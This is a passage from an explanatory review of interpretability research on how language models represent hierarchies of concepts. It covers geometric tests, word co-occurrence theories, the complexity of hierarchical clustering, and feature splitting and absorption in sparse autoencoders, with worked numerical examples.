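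In one baseline, each concept is given a random parent, and the cosine moves far from 0. This answers the simplest form of the objection, because the test compares the parent's vector with the step from parent to child, and these two vectors are related. If the vectors of a child and a supposed parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent's vector and the step is −0.71. To pass the test, the child's vector has to contain the whole of the parent's.

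Shuffling the vectors among the tokens is a harder test. The shuffled vectors also pass, as the bleggs did, because a child's words are among its parent's words, so the parent's average already contains them. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The shuffled vectors then gave a cosine of around −0.2, while the real ones stayed near 0. Unrelated words should give about −0.2. If the word vectors are perpendicular and each parent has twice as many words as its child, the split gives −0.24.

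The results for the real vectors hold after the split because words of one kind resemble each other, so two samples of animals have similar averages. Together with the test on unseen words, this is good evidence that the vectors reflect the categories. The simplices are much weaker evidence, since a handful of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost always form one. In reply, Park defends the simplices mainly as a consequence of the definitions.

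### Word statistics can produce the geometry

A hierarchy in the vectors might come from the text rather than from anything special about language models. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. In their fit, each extra step between two words in WordNet's hierarchy divides a measure of this tendency by about 3.4.

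Word2vec is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. These vectors can be closely approximated from the main patterns in a table of how often each pair of words occurs together compared with chance. Nava and Wyart proved what those patterns are when the words form an evenly branching tree and words farther apart in the tree occur together less often. The strongest pattern has the same sign for every word. The next separates the two main branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones separate birds from fish or flowers from trees.

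To check this, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each starting word. The main patterns in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than they did with shuffled labels. Nava and Wyart then repeated Park's angle test on vectors calculated from their fitted curve alone. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parent.

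The geometry exists, but a table of word counts is enough to produce it, so right angles at the output don't show that a model has learned a mechanism for handling kinds and subkinds. The study leaves out words with several meanings, which a language model has to interpret from context. It also doesn't extend the theory to the training of transformers, the type of network that language models use.

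### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

An earlier theory describes how such patterns could emerge during training. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies networks that learn to list an item's properties. The networks are linear, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A single layer can compute anything that two such layers can, but two layers learn differently.

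Their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The version here adds two properties to simplify the arithmetic. All four items grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. A table can record this with a 1 wherever an item has a property and a 0 elsewhere.

A singular value decomposition splits the table into independent patterns, each linking a contrast among the items to a group of properties. The singular value s measures a pattern's strength. Here, s is the square root of a sum based on how many properties the items share. Each item has three properties, two animals or two plants share two, and an animal and a plant share one. For the pattern that gives all items the same sign, the sum is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so s = √7. For animals against plants, it is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so s = √3.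 For canary against salmon, it is 3 − 2 = 1, so s = 1.

In a two-layer network that starts with very small weights, Saxe and colleagues showed that each pattern stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly to its full strength. The time this takes is approximately

t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the speed of learning and ε is the small starting strength. With ε = 0.01, the results are:

| Distinction | Singular value | Learning time (in units of τ) |
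|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 2.1 |
| Animals and plants | 1.73 | 3.0 |
| Canary and salmon | 1 | 4.6 |
| Oak and rose | 1 | 4.6 |

Broad distinctions are stronger because they involve more items and more shared properties, so the network learns them earlier. After learning only the first two patterns, it correctly predicts that a canary moves and has no roots, but gives 0.5 for both flying and swimming. It has learned "animal" but does not yet distinguish the two animals. A network with a single layer of weights does not learn in these stages, because all its patterns approach their final strength at the same relative rate.

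Earlier simulations of a nonlinear network showed the same order, with animals separating from plants before birds separated from fish. The theory is therefore a plausible account of how hierarchy emerges, but language models learn from text rather than tables of properties. Nava and Wyart's result supports part of the theory, since broad distinctions are also the strongest patterns in Gemma's finished vectors, but it doesn't show that Gemma learned those distinctions first.

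### Hierarchy inside the model

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hierarchy also exists in the middle layers and affects what models write, using four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The hierarchies cover places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and include names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". The study uses only relations that the model already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

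Their method uses a linear map to approximate how the model gets from the name of a child in the hierarchy to the name of its parent. Running the map backwards gives a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". The researchers fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others. For example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time. With shuffled parent labels, accuracy was below 2% in all four models. The researchers also tried to change the model's answer, for instance by subtracting "part of France" from the representation of Paris and adding "part of Germany". This made the new parent more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size.

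The directions were better for identifying relations than for changing the model's answers. In Qwen3 14B, they identified the parents of organisms 80% of the time but changed the answer in only 12% of cases. Directions learned in one domain often identified parents in another, but rarely changed the model's answers there. The information is present in all these cases, but the model may not use it in the form that the method extracts.

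Sakata and colleagues also tested whether changing a parent affects the levels above it. After they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia when asked about the city's region and continent. When all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the region and continent should have stayed the same, they did in 85% of cases.

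These results fit a hierarchy better than a set of unrelated facts. But the continent changed more often than the targeted country, so the change in continent can't always have followed from a change in country. The edit may have moved the city towards Africa in general rather than to Morocco specifically. Sakata and colleagues don't claim that the edit rewrites a complete tree.

### Shared neurons and clusters of features

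Related concepts also share neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, recorded the activations of MLP neurons on many tokens and arranged them in a matrix A. They then approximated it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, made of a small group of neurons. Y records how strongly each feature contributes to each token and can't contain negative numbers, so features can only add to one another. Applying the same procedure to the features, with fewer columns each time, merges them into broader ones. In GPT-2 Small, on sentences about time, features for single days merged into features for parts of the week and then into one for "day of the week".

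The merging is weak evidence by itself, since having fewer columns forces features to combine, but the neurons behind the features are more informative. The features for the seven days of the week share a core group of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. Saturday and Sunday share more neurons with each other than with the working days. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core group raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 points and lowered the scores of most other days, though it raised "Wednesday" by 0.6.

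Here the broad concept and the narrow ones have separate parts that affect the output as we would expect if the concepts formed a hierarchy. The demonstration covers one small family of concepts, and the method has so far used at most 400 features per layer.

*The Geometry of Concepts*, by Li, Michaud and colleagues, describes how SAE latents are arranged at three scales. At the smallest scale, groups of latents form parallelograms, as with man, woman, king and queen. At the middle scale, latents that are active on the same texts also tend to point in similar directions, and those for mathematics and code form a region that the paper compares to a lobe of the brain. At the largest scale, the cloud of latents is stretched more in some directions than others, most strongly in the middle layers. The lobes suggest that broad subject areas exist, but a tree would also require the small groups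 to nest inside the larger ones, which structure at three scales does not establish.

### Structures that are not trees

Days of the week share a core group of neurons. *Geometry of Features Learned by Language Models* shows that they also lie on a circle in GPT-2 Small, and that months and years of the twentieth century lie on circles too.

In that example, *Geometry of Features Learned by Language Models* takes the representations from an SAE on the model's seventh layer. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use such circles to calculate with days and months, for example to work out which day comes three days after Friday. On the circle of days, adding three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn.

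A tree can place the seven days under "day of the week", but it can't record their order. Dividing the week into smaller groups separates some neighbouring days, such as Sunday and Monday. The circle also differs from the simplex that Park and colleagues predict for sibling categories, because a simplex with seven corners needs six dimensions and a circle needs only two. The findings don't necessarily conflict, since the circles are in inner layers and the simplex argument concerns the output. A circle could also be a two-dimensional view of a higher-dimensional shape.

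It is unclear how common such shapes are. In a comment on the post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a researcher who looked for them in about 2,000 clusters of latents from Mistral 7B reports that only the weekdays and months looked clearly interesting. The researcher adds that the search method or the SAEs may have missed others.

Places vary continuously in latitude and longitude, and Nava and Wyart cite work that recovers a map of cities from word statistics alone. Detroit and Windsor face each other across a river, but a tree of cities, countries and continents puts them under different countries. The map and the tree are both correct, and a model could represent both.

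Attributes such as colour cut across kinds. Saxe and colleagues contrast dogs, which have many properties in common, with blue things, which may have only their colour in common. Their theory can be used to calculate how a shared colour changes a hierarchy. If "is yellow" is added to the table of properties as something the canary and the rose share, the singular values become 2.86, 1.73, 1.36 and 1. The second pattern still separates animals from plants, and its strength is unchanged. But the third now separates the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak, so a distinction that cuts across the tree has replaced its lower level. Once the network has learned these three patterns, it predicts correctly which items are yellow, but it still gives the canary a value of only 0.75 for flying and as much as 0.25 for swimming.

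In a directed acyclic graph, a child can have several parents, so the canary could be listed under both "animal" and "yellow thing". The graph would still not show the order of the weekdays or the distance between two cities.

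## What makes one hierarchy the right one, and how hard is it to find?

The same items can often form several sensible trees. A tree based on ancestry groups dolphins with badgers, because both are mammals, and penguins with pigeons, because both are birds. A tree based on habitat groups dolphins with penguins, because both depend on the sea. A tree based on use groups dolphins with pigeons, because armed forces have trained dolphins to find mines and pigeons to carry messages. All three trees are accurate, but each groups animals that the other two separate.

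A language model is trained on text about ancestry, habitat and use, so it may represent all three groupings. Anyone who wants a single hierarchy therefore needs a standard for choosing one and a method for finding the hierarchy that best meets that standard.

### What a second parent costs

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) removes some of the conflict because an entry can have more than one parent, so the dolphin can appear under "mammals", "sea animals" and "working animals". However, a DAG takes longer to read. If every entry below the top level of a seven-level, ten-way tree had two parents, each list below the top one would grow from 10 labels to 20, and a reader looking for one feature would have to read 130 labels instead of 70. Each feature would also have up to 72 broader entries above it instead of six.

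In return, the reader has more than one route to each feature. The venomous platypus could appear under both "mammals" and "venomous animals". But a DAG still needs a standard for choosing which groups to include. Ten animals can form 1,023 different groups, and a DAG that included them all would be useless as a summary.

### Four possible standards

Researchers can judge a hierarchy by whether it agrees with people's categories, either by comparing it with WordNet or by asking readers whether its groups make sense. A hierarchy that passes will be easy to use, but people devised all three animal trees, so this standard can't show which one is right. A model's own categories may also differ from any that people use.

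By another standard, the best tree is the one that lets a reader infer the most about items they haven't examined. That depends on what the reader wants to predict. A tree based on ancestry helps predict that young dolphins drink milk, while one based on habitat helps predict that dolphins have flippers. With a model's features, the reader would usually want to predict what the model writes.

A hierarchy is causally faithful if changing one of its entries in the model has the effects the hierarchy implies. This standard tests the hierarchy against the model's computation, but more than one hierarchy may meet it. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same language model behaviour, depending on how they do the analysis.

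The fourth standard is the shortest total description. It needs no human judges, and researchers can calculate it for any proposed hierarchy.

### Two trees measured in bits

Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which labels apply to each text in a long series. If a label applies with probability p, the best code for it needs an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per text. A label that applies to half the texts costs 1 bit. One that applies to an eighth of them costs only 0.54 bits, because "no" is usually the right guess.

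Suppose that out of every 16 texts, four are about animals, eight are set outdoors and two are about birds. Three of the animal texts are set outdoors, including both bird texts, so "birds" could go under either "animals" or "outdoors". For every text, the sender reports whether each broad label applies, but reports whether the text is about birds only when the parent label applies, because otherwise the answer must be no.

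Under "animals", the bird question needs an answer for a quarter of the texts, and half of the answers are yes. Recording the answers takes 1/4 × H(1/2) = 0.25 bits per text. Under "outdoors", the question needs an answer for half of the texts, and a quarter of the answers are yes, so recording them takes 1/2 × H(1/4) = 0.41 bits per text.

| Position of "birds" | Bits for the broad labels | Bits for "birds" | Total |
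|---|---|---|---|
| No parent | 1.81 | 0.54 | 2.35 |
| Under "outdoors" | 1.81 | 0.41 | 2.22 |
| Under "animals" | 1.81 | 0.25 | 2.06 |
| Under both | 1.81 | 0.17 | 1.98 |

The shortest description depends on the texts as well as the concepts. Here the better tree puts "birds" under "animals", as most people would, but only because "animals" is the rarer label. If eight texts were about animals and four were set outdoors, the description lengths would swap, and the better tree would put "birds" under "outdoors".

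The DAG in the last row needs fewer bits than either tree. Naming the extra parent in a dictionary of 64,000 latents takes about 16 bits, but the sender does this only once, and the shorter code makes up for it after about 200 texts. With enough text, minimising description length means adding any link that makes the code even slightly shorter, however hard the graph becomes to read.

### Sparse autoencoders as compression

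Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this standard to SAEs. The sender transmits the strengths of the active latents, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation vector. If the dictionary has M latents and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ M)

because the sender has to identify each active latent as well as give its strength. The decoder itself also costs bits, but only once.

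An SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit strengths takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 numbers directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one is active at a time. The paper gives a figure of 13,993 bits for this, but its formula gives about 2,006: 1,999 to identify the sequence and 7 for the strength. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but the comparison favours it because it loses some information and the alternatives lose none.

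Sparsity alone would favour the dictionary with one active latent. To see what description length favours, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned latents that resembled whole digits from the data. The densest ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

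Sparsity and description length also lead to different choices about hierarchy. A plain SAE can divide the animal texts between a latent for birds and a latent for all other animals. In the example above, each is active on an eighth of the texts, so their combined L0 is 0.25, and sending them separately takes H(1/8) + H(1/8) = 1.09 bits. A tree with "birds" under "animals" has a higher L0, 0.375, but takes 1.06 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues find that in such cases the tree always has the shorter description, whereas the separate latents are always sparser. Their greater sparsity is part of the theory of feature absorption.

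However, the tree takes fewer bits only because the code for the two separate latents doesn't use the fact that they never occur together. A sender with those latents could report birds first, and report other animals only if the text was not about birds, which would also take 1.06 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues restrict the code so that people can understand each latent without checking the rest, a property they call independent additivity. Trees keep this property at the level of the whole tree, because each child has only one path to the top. In general, then, researchers can use description length to compare hierarchies only after deciding which codes a reader can follow.

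### The number of possible trees

Trying every tree works only for a handful of items. Consider rooted trees in which every split has two branches. Two items can form only one such tree. A third item can join it in three places: on either branch or above the root. Each new item creates two more places for the next, so the fourth has five and the fifth has seven. In total, n items have

1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3)

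trees, a product that mathematicians write as (2n − 3)!!. This gives 15 trees for four items, 34,459,425 for ten and about 8 × 10²¹ for 20. A computer that checked a billion trees per second would need about 260,000 years for the 20 items.

A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. Twenty names have about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, yet a computer can sort them almost instantly without trying each order. Whether trees allow a similar shortcut depends on what makes a tree good.

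### Dasgupta's cost

Many methods for building trees from data are procedures without a stated goal, such as "merge the two most similar groups and repeat". Dasgupta (2015), in *A cost function for similarity-based hierarchical clustering*, proposed a goal. Every pair of items i and j has a similarity w_ij, and the cost of a tree is

cost = Σ w_ij × (number of items in the smallest group that contains both i and j)

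where the sum runs over all pairs. A pair that separates at the top of the tree counts n times, and a pair that stays together until the end counts only twice. The cheapest tree therefore keeps similar items together for as long as possible.

Each of the six pairs among the dolphin, badger, penguin and pigeon matches in exactly one respect, and has similarity a if that is ancestry, h if it is habitat and u if it is use. The tree that splits first by ancestry keeps the two pairs with shared ancestry together until the final splits and separates the other four pairs at the top. Its cost is 2 × 2a + 4 × (2h + 2u) = 4a + 8h + 8u. The costs of the trees that split first by habitat or by use follow the same pattern.

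| Similarities (a, h, u) | Tree by ancestry | Tree by habitat | Tree by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 36 | 40 | 44 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 44 | 40 | 36 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

When the three respects count equally, the other 12 trees also have a cost of 20. Dasgupta proved that if all pairs of n items are equally similar, every tree with two-way splits has a cost of (n³ − n)/3. Choosing a tree by Dasgupta's cost formula therefore means choosing how to measure similarity. For latents, researchers could use the angle between two latents' directions or how often the two fire together, and these measures may favour different trees.

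*Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) requires that, at a minimum, any such formula give the best possible score to the data's natural underlying tree, if one exists. Dasgupta's cost meets this requirement. But the requirement doesn't determine which tree should score best in cases like the animals, where the similarities come from several trees at once.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

Dasgupta also proved that finding the tree that minimises the objective function is NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for finding it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. No fast algorithm can therefore find this tree in every case, assuming that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems in NP have no fast algorithm.

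The proof turns a logic puzzle into a clustering problem. Each variable becomes two points, one for the variable and one for its negation. The similarities force the top split of the best tree to separate every pair, so the split assigns each variable true or false. If the puzzle has a solution, this assignment is one.

Fast algorithms can still find fairly cheap trees. Dasgupta's method looks for a split of the items into groups S and S′ that makes the ratio

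w(S, S′) / (|S| × |S′|)

small, where w(S, S′) is the total similarity across the split. It then repeats this within each group. Finding the smallest ratio, a problem called sparsest cut, is itself NP-hard, so the method uses an approximate answer. Charikar and Chatziafratis (2016), in *Approximate Hierarchical Clustering via Sparsest Cut and Spreading Metrics*, proved that the resulting tree costs at most a constant times √(log n) as much as the cheapest one. This bound needs no unproved assumption. For ten million items, √(ln n) is about 4, but the bound leaves the constant open.

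Charikar and Chatziafratis also proved that if the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis is true and P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tree within any fixed factor of the optimum, whether 2 or 1,000.

The hypothesis concerns networks in which every point has the same number of links. Under the hypothesis, for every η above zero there is a fraction δ for which it is NP-hard to tell two kinds of network apart. In the first kind, some group containing a fraction δ of the points has at most a fraction η of its links leading outside the group. In the second, every group of that size has at least a fraction 1 − η of its links leading outside.

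Under this hypothesis, it is also hard to tell whether a network has a tree with cost at most ε × n × (number of links) or whether every tree has cost at least c√ε × n × (number of links), for some constant c. The second bound is c/√ε times the first, a factor that grows without limit as ε shrinks. *Hierarchical Clustering via Spreading Metrics* (2016) reaches the same conclusion from the same hypothesis.

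A tree with nearly the lowest cost can still be the wrong one. When the animals' similarities are 3, 2 and 1, the tree by use has the highest cost of all 15 trees, but its cost is only 22% higher than that of the tree by ancestry.

Another guarantee has the same weakness. *A Revenue Function for Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering* (2022) discusses a "revenue" equal to the number of items times their total pairwise similarity, minus Dasgupta's cost, so the tree with the highest revenue also has the lowest cost. Average linkage, a common method that keeps merging the two groups with the highest average similarity, always achieves at least a third of the best revenue. In the animal example, the tree by ancestry has a revenue of 12 and the tree by use has 4, so even the worst tree would meet this guarantee.

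Average linkage finds the best tree for these four animals, but merging step by step doesn't always do so. In an example from *Data Structures & Algorithms for Exact Inference in Hierarchical Clustering* (2020), a greedy method of this kind produced a tree that scored 44.08, while an exact search found one that scored 40.08 (lower is better).

### The 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A unique game is a set of constraints on pairs of variables, in which the value of either variable in a pair determines the value the other must have.

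*OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the exact theorem. It means that for any fixed ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ.

The Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis implies the Unique Games Conjecture, but a proof of the conjecture doesn't prove the hypothesis, so the limit on approximating Dasgupta's cost still depends on the hypothesis. The proof makes the hypothesis somewhat more credible, because the hypothesis would have been false if the conjecture were false.

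The same release contains hardness results for sparsest cut. These may limit algorithms that use sparsest cut to build trees, but other algorithms might avoid that step. The NP-hardness results still depend on P ≠ NP, and none of the released results help settle whether that is true, as Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026).

### Hard problems before and after the tree

An SAE finds the latents that researchers then arrange, and the ideal version of its task is also NP-hard. Even with a finished dictionary, there is no known fast way to find the fewest directions that rebuild a given vector. Suppose the vector consists of 30 ones, and every direction in the dictionary has three ones and zeros elsewhere. Rebuilding the vector takes at least ten directions, and ten are enough only if their ones cover all 30 positions without overlapping. Deciding whether a list of triples contains such a cover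 is a classic NP-hard problem when the list can be any length.

Learning the sparsest dictionary for a set of vectors is also NP-hard. SAEs avoid both searches. The encoder chooses the active latents in a single step, and training improves the dictionary gradually, with no guarantee that the result is the best possible.

Testing a hierarchy against the model's behaviour can lead to another hard problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the search for circuits in multi-layer perceptrons. One problem it covers is finding a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the network's output for a given input on its own. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximate solution.

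Using a shallow network doesn't remove the difficulty. The problem is W[1]-hard with respect to parameters such as depth. Under the standard assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], if an algorithm's running time is polynomial in the network's size for every fixed depth, the exponent must grow with the depth.

The assumption that FPT ≠ W[1] lost some support in October 2026, when OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis had ruled out certain fast algorithms for finding k points in a network that all link to one another, which would have been enough to prove FPT ≠ W[1]. The assumption may still be true, and the NP-hardness results don't depend on it.

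Fast algorithms can answer less demanding questions about circuits. A quasi-minimal circuit works on its own and contains at least one neuron that it can't work without, though other neurons in it may be superfluous. A researcher can find such a circuit by removing neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks, then putting the last one back. The researcher learns that this neuron is essential to the circuit, but not which others are.

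### Why real features may be easier

NP-hardness means that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm solves every case. The hard cases in these proofs are often artificial, like the similarities Dasgupta derived from logic puzzles. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis on the grounds that little is known about the cases that arise in real networks, and that existing methods often fail in experiments. These are good reasons not to assume that real cases are easy, but they don't show that real cases are hard.

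Dasgupta also studied data with a clear structure, in which the items are divided equally between two hidden groups. Two items are linked with probability p if they belong to the same group and with a lower probability q if they don't. He proved that the best-scoring tree will very probably contain a split that separates the groups almost perfectly. For ten million items with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, his formula limits the misplaced items to about 7% of each group. For one million items, the formula gives a value above one sixth, the maximum his proof permits, so it guarantees nothing, although the actual errors could still be small.

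This theorem describes the optimal tree but doesn't give a fast way to find it. Other methods can recover such groups directly for suitable values of p and q. When the groups are this distinct, there is also less doubt about which tree is right.

Similar theorems exist for SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a training method can recover every feature in artificial data. The features have random directions, and each activation vector is the sum of a fixed number of them, chosen uniformly at random. During training, the method adjusts each latent's offset so that the latent fires on a chosen share of the inputs. Chen and colleagues observed that latents learn features best when they fire about as often as the features occur. If the chosen share lies in a suitable range, then with high probability every feature has a latent that points in almost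 exactly the same direction.

The theorem requires at least about n × p^(−s) latents. With s = 3 features per input and p = 0.001, this is a billion latents for each feature. Chen and colleagues needed far fewer in practice. A version of the method with several firing rates used 8,192 latents to recover all 128 features in one artificial dataset, but with a badly chosen range of rates it recovered only 3.9% of them to the same accuracy.

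Results on a real language model were much less stable. When Chen and colleagues trained the SAE several times from different random starting points, only 0.37% of its latents had a close match in another run, compared with 0.32% for a TopK SAE.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result about standard SAEs in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. These SAEs recover the true features when each feature is almost always absent. Otherwise, some of the recovered features generally shrink or vanish.

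Neither theorem, as stated, covers cases where one feature implies another, because both treat all features as equally common. "Corgi" has to be rarer than "dog" unless every text about dogs is about corgis. The random choice of features in Chen and colleagues' theorem also rules out implication. With 1,000 features and three per input, an input with the corgi feature would have the dog feature only about 0.2% of the time, but a hierarchy requires it to have the dog feature every time.

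Chen and colleagues state that their full analysis allows more general patterns of feature strengths. A guarantee that covers a hierarchy would also have to deal with a competing dictionary in which the corgi latent points along the sum of the dog and corgi directions. That dictionary rebuilds the same vectors with fewer active latents, so sparsity favours it over the true features.

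## What happens to broad and narrow concepts when the dictionary grows?

A dictionary with a few hundred latents has room for at most one for dogs, while a larger dictionary also has room for corgis and dachshunds. Ideally, the dog latent would stay the same and the narrower ones would appear beneath it, so that each increase in size added a level to a hierarchy. In practice, the broad latent often splits into narrow ones. It may also remain but have gaps, firing on most dogs but never on corgis. In small dictionaries, broad latents instead pick up unwanted traces of narrow concepts that have no latent of their own.

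### Feature splitting

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of several sizes on the 512 MLP neurons of a small language model. In the larger dictionaries, clusters of similar latents replaced single broad ones, a pattern they called feature splitting. One example is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data using letters, digits and a few symbols.

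| Dictionary size | Latents for base64 |
|---|---|
| 512 | One, active on all base64 text |
| 4,096 | Three: mainly letters, mainly digits, and strings that encode ordinary text |
| 16,384 | Many more |

The three latents in the middle row together cover roughly the same text as the single latent above them. The split between letters and digits also matters for prediction. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another, and the latent for digits does much less to raise the probability of a digit coming next.

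The latent for "the" in mathematical writing splits in a similar way. In the smallest dictionary, this single latent makes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. A larger dictionary has a latent for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

This seemed to give researchers an easy way to build a hierarchy. They could train dictionaries of increasing size, link each latent to the narrower ones that fire on the same tokens, and read the result from the smallest dictionary to the largest. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model has very many fine-grained features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one latent. If so, a small dictionary summarises a large one, and it matters less which size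 is "correct". Other researchers dispute whether the narrowest latents are the model's real units.

Even in this first study, the links did not form a tree. Some latents split as the dictionary grew, but others merged, so a narrow latent could be linked to several broad ones. The links also connect separately trained dictionaries, and nothing in the training makes the latents of one correspond to those of another.

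Splitting does little harm if the pieces are easy to recognise. Anyone who wants to detect base64 can watch three latents instead of one. The harm is greater when the broad latent remains in the larger dictionary and seems intact, but no longer fires on everything its label covers.

### Why sparsity makes the dog latent skip corgis

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The failure follows from the rule that keeps most latents at zero. Suppose the perpendicular vectors p and c, each of length 1, represent "dog" and "corgi". A text about another kind of dog produces the activation vector p. A text about a corgi produces p + c, because a corgi is also a dog.

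A faithful dictionary contains p and c, and both latents fire on a corgi. An absorbed dictionary contains p and the combined direction p + c, and only the combined latent fires on a corgi. SAEs with an L1 penalty normally keep every direction at length 1, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by lengthening the directions and lowering the strengths. The combined direction is therefore (p + c)/√2, and it needs a strength of √2 to reconstruct p + c.

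| Input | Dictionary | Strengths | L0 | L1 cost | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other dog | Faithful | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other dog | Absorbed | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corgi | Faithful | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Corgi | Absorbed | 0 and √2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both inputs exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. That term is lower for the absorbed dictionary, whether it counts active latents or adds up their strengths, so the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss however small the term's weight. No dictionary could have a lower L1 penalty on these inputs, because the strengths of unit directions must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild. TopK training also favours the absorbed dictionary. If k = 1, the faithful dictionary can use only one latent on a corgi and leaves an error of 1, while the absorbed one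 leaves none.

The encoder has to keep the dog latent at zero on corgis, and an ordinary encoder can do this with the row p − c. The row's dot product with a dog of another breed is (p − c) · p = 1, and with a corgi it is (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0. For the combined latent, the row √2c gives 0 on a dog of another breed and √2 on a corgi. The decoder's direction for "dog" is still p, so a researcher who looked only at the decoder directions would not see that the dog latent fails to fire on corgis.

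Training can also reach this state gradually. Suppose the dog latent's row is p − δc and the other latent's direction is c + δp, rescaled to length 1, where δ runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (absorbed). Reconstruction is perfect throughout, and the L1 cost on a corgi is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result without fixing the length of the directions, in which case the cost falls from 2 to 1.

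They also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only with another, without changing how often it occurred, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one but still recovered the two unrelated features. If the strength of the broad feature varies, its latent may fire weakly rather than not at all.

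A larger dictionary has room for more narrow latents, and each can remove another group of cases from the broad latent. Suppose that out of 100 texts about dogs, 40 mention no breed, 30 are about labradors, 20 about corgis and 10 about dachshunds. If each breed's latent fully absorbs the dog direction, the number of texts on which the dog latent fires falls as follows.

| Breeds with their own latent | Dog texts on which the dog latent fires |
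|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Labrador | 70 |
| Labrador, corgi | 50 |
| Labrador, corgi, dachshund | 40 |

Everything the latent fires on is still about dogs, so its strongest snippets would still earn it the label "dogs".

Absorption also hides the relation that a hierarchy is built on. In the model, "dog" is active whenever "corgi" is. In the absorbed dictionary, the two latents never fire together, so a method that looks for parents among latents that do would treat them as unrelated or even as opposites. Evidence of the relation appears instead in the latents' directions, since the cosine between p and the combined direction is 0.71, compared with 0 between p and c.

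### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in real language models, Chanin and colleagues needed a broad concept with indisputable members, and chose the first letter of a word. "Short" starts with S, so a feature for the word "short" implies a feature for "starts with S".

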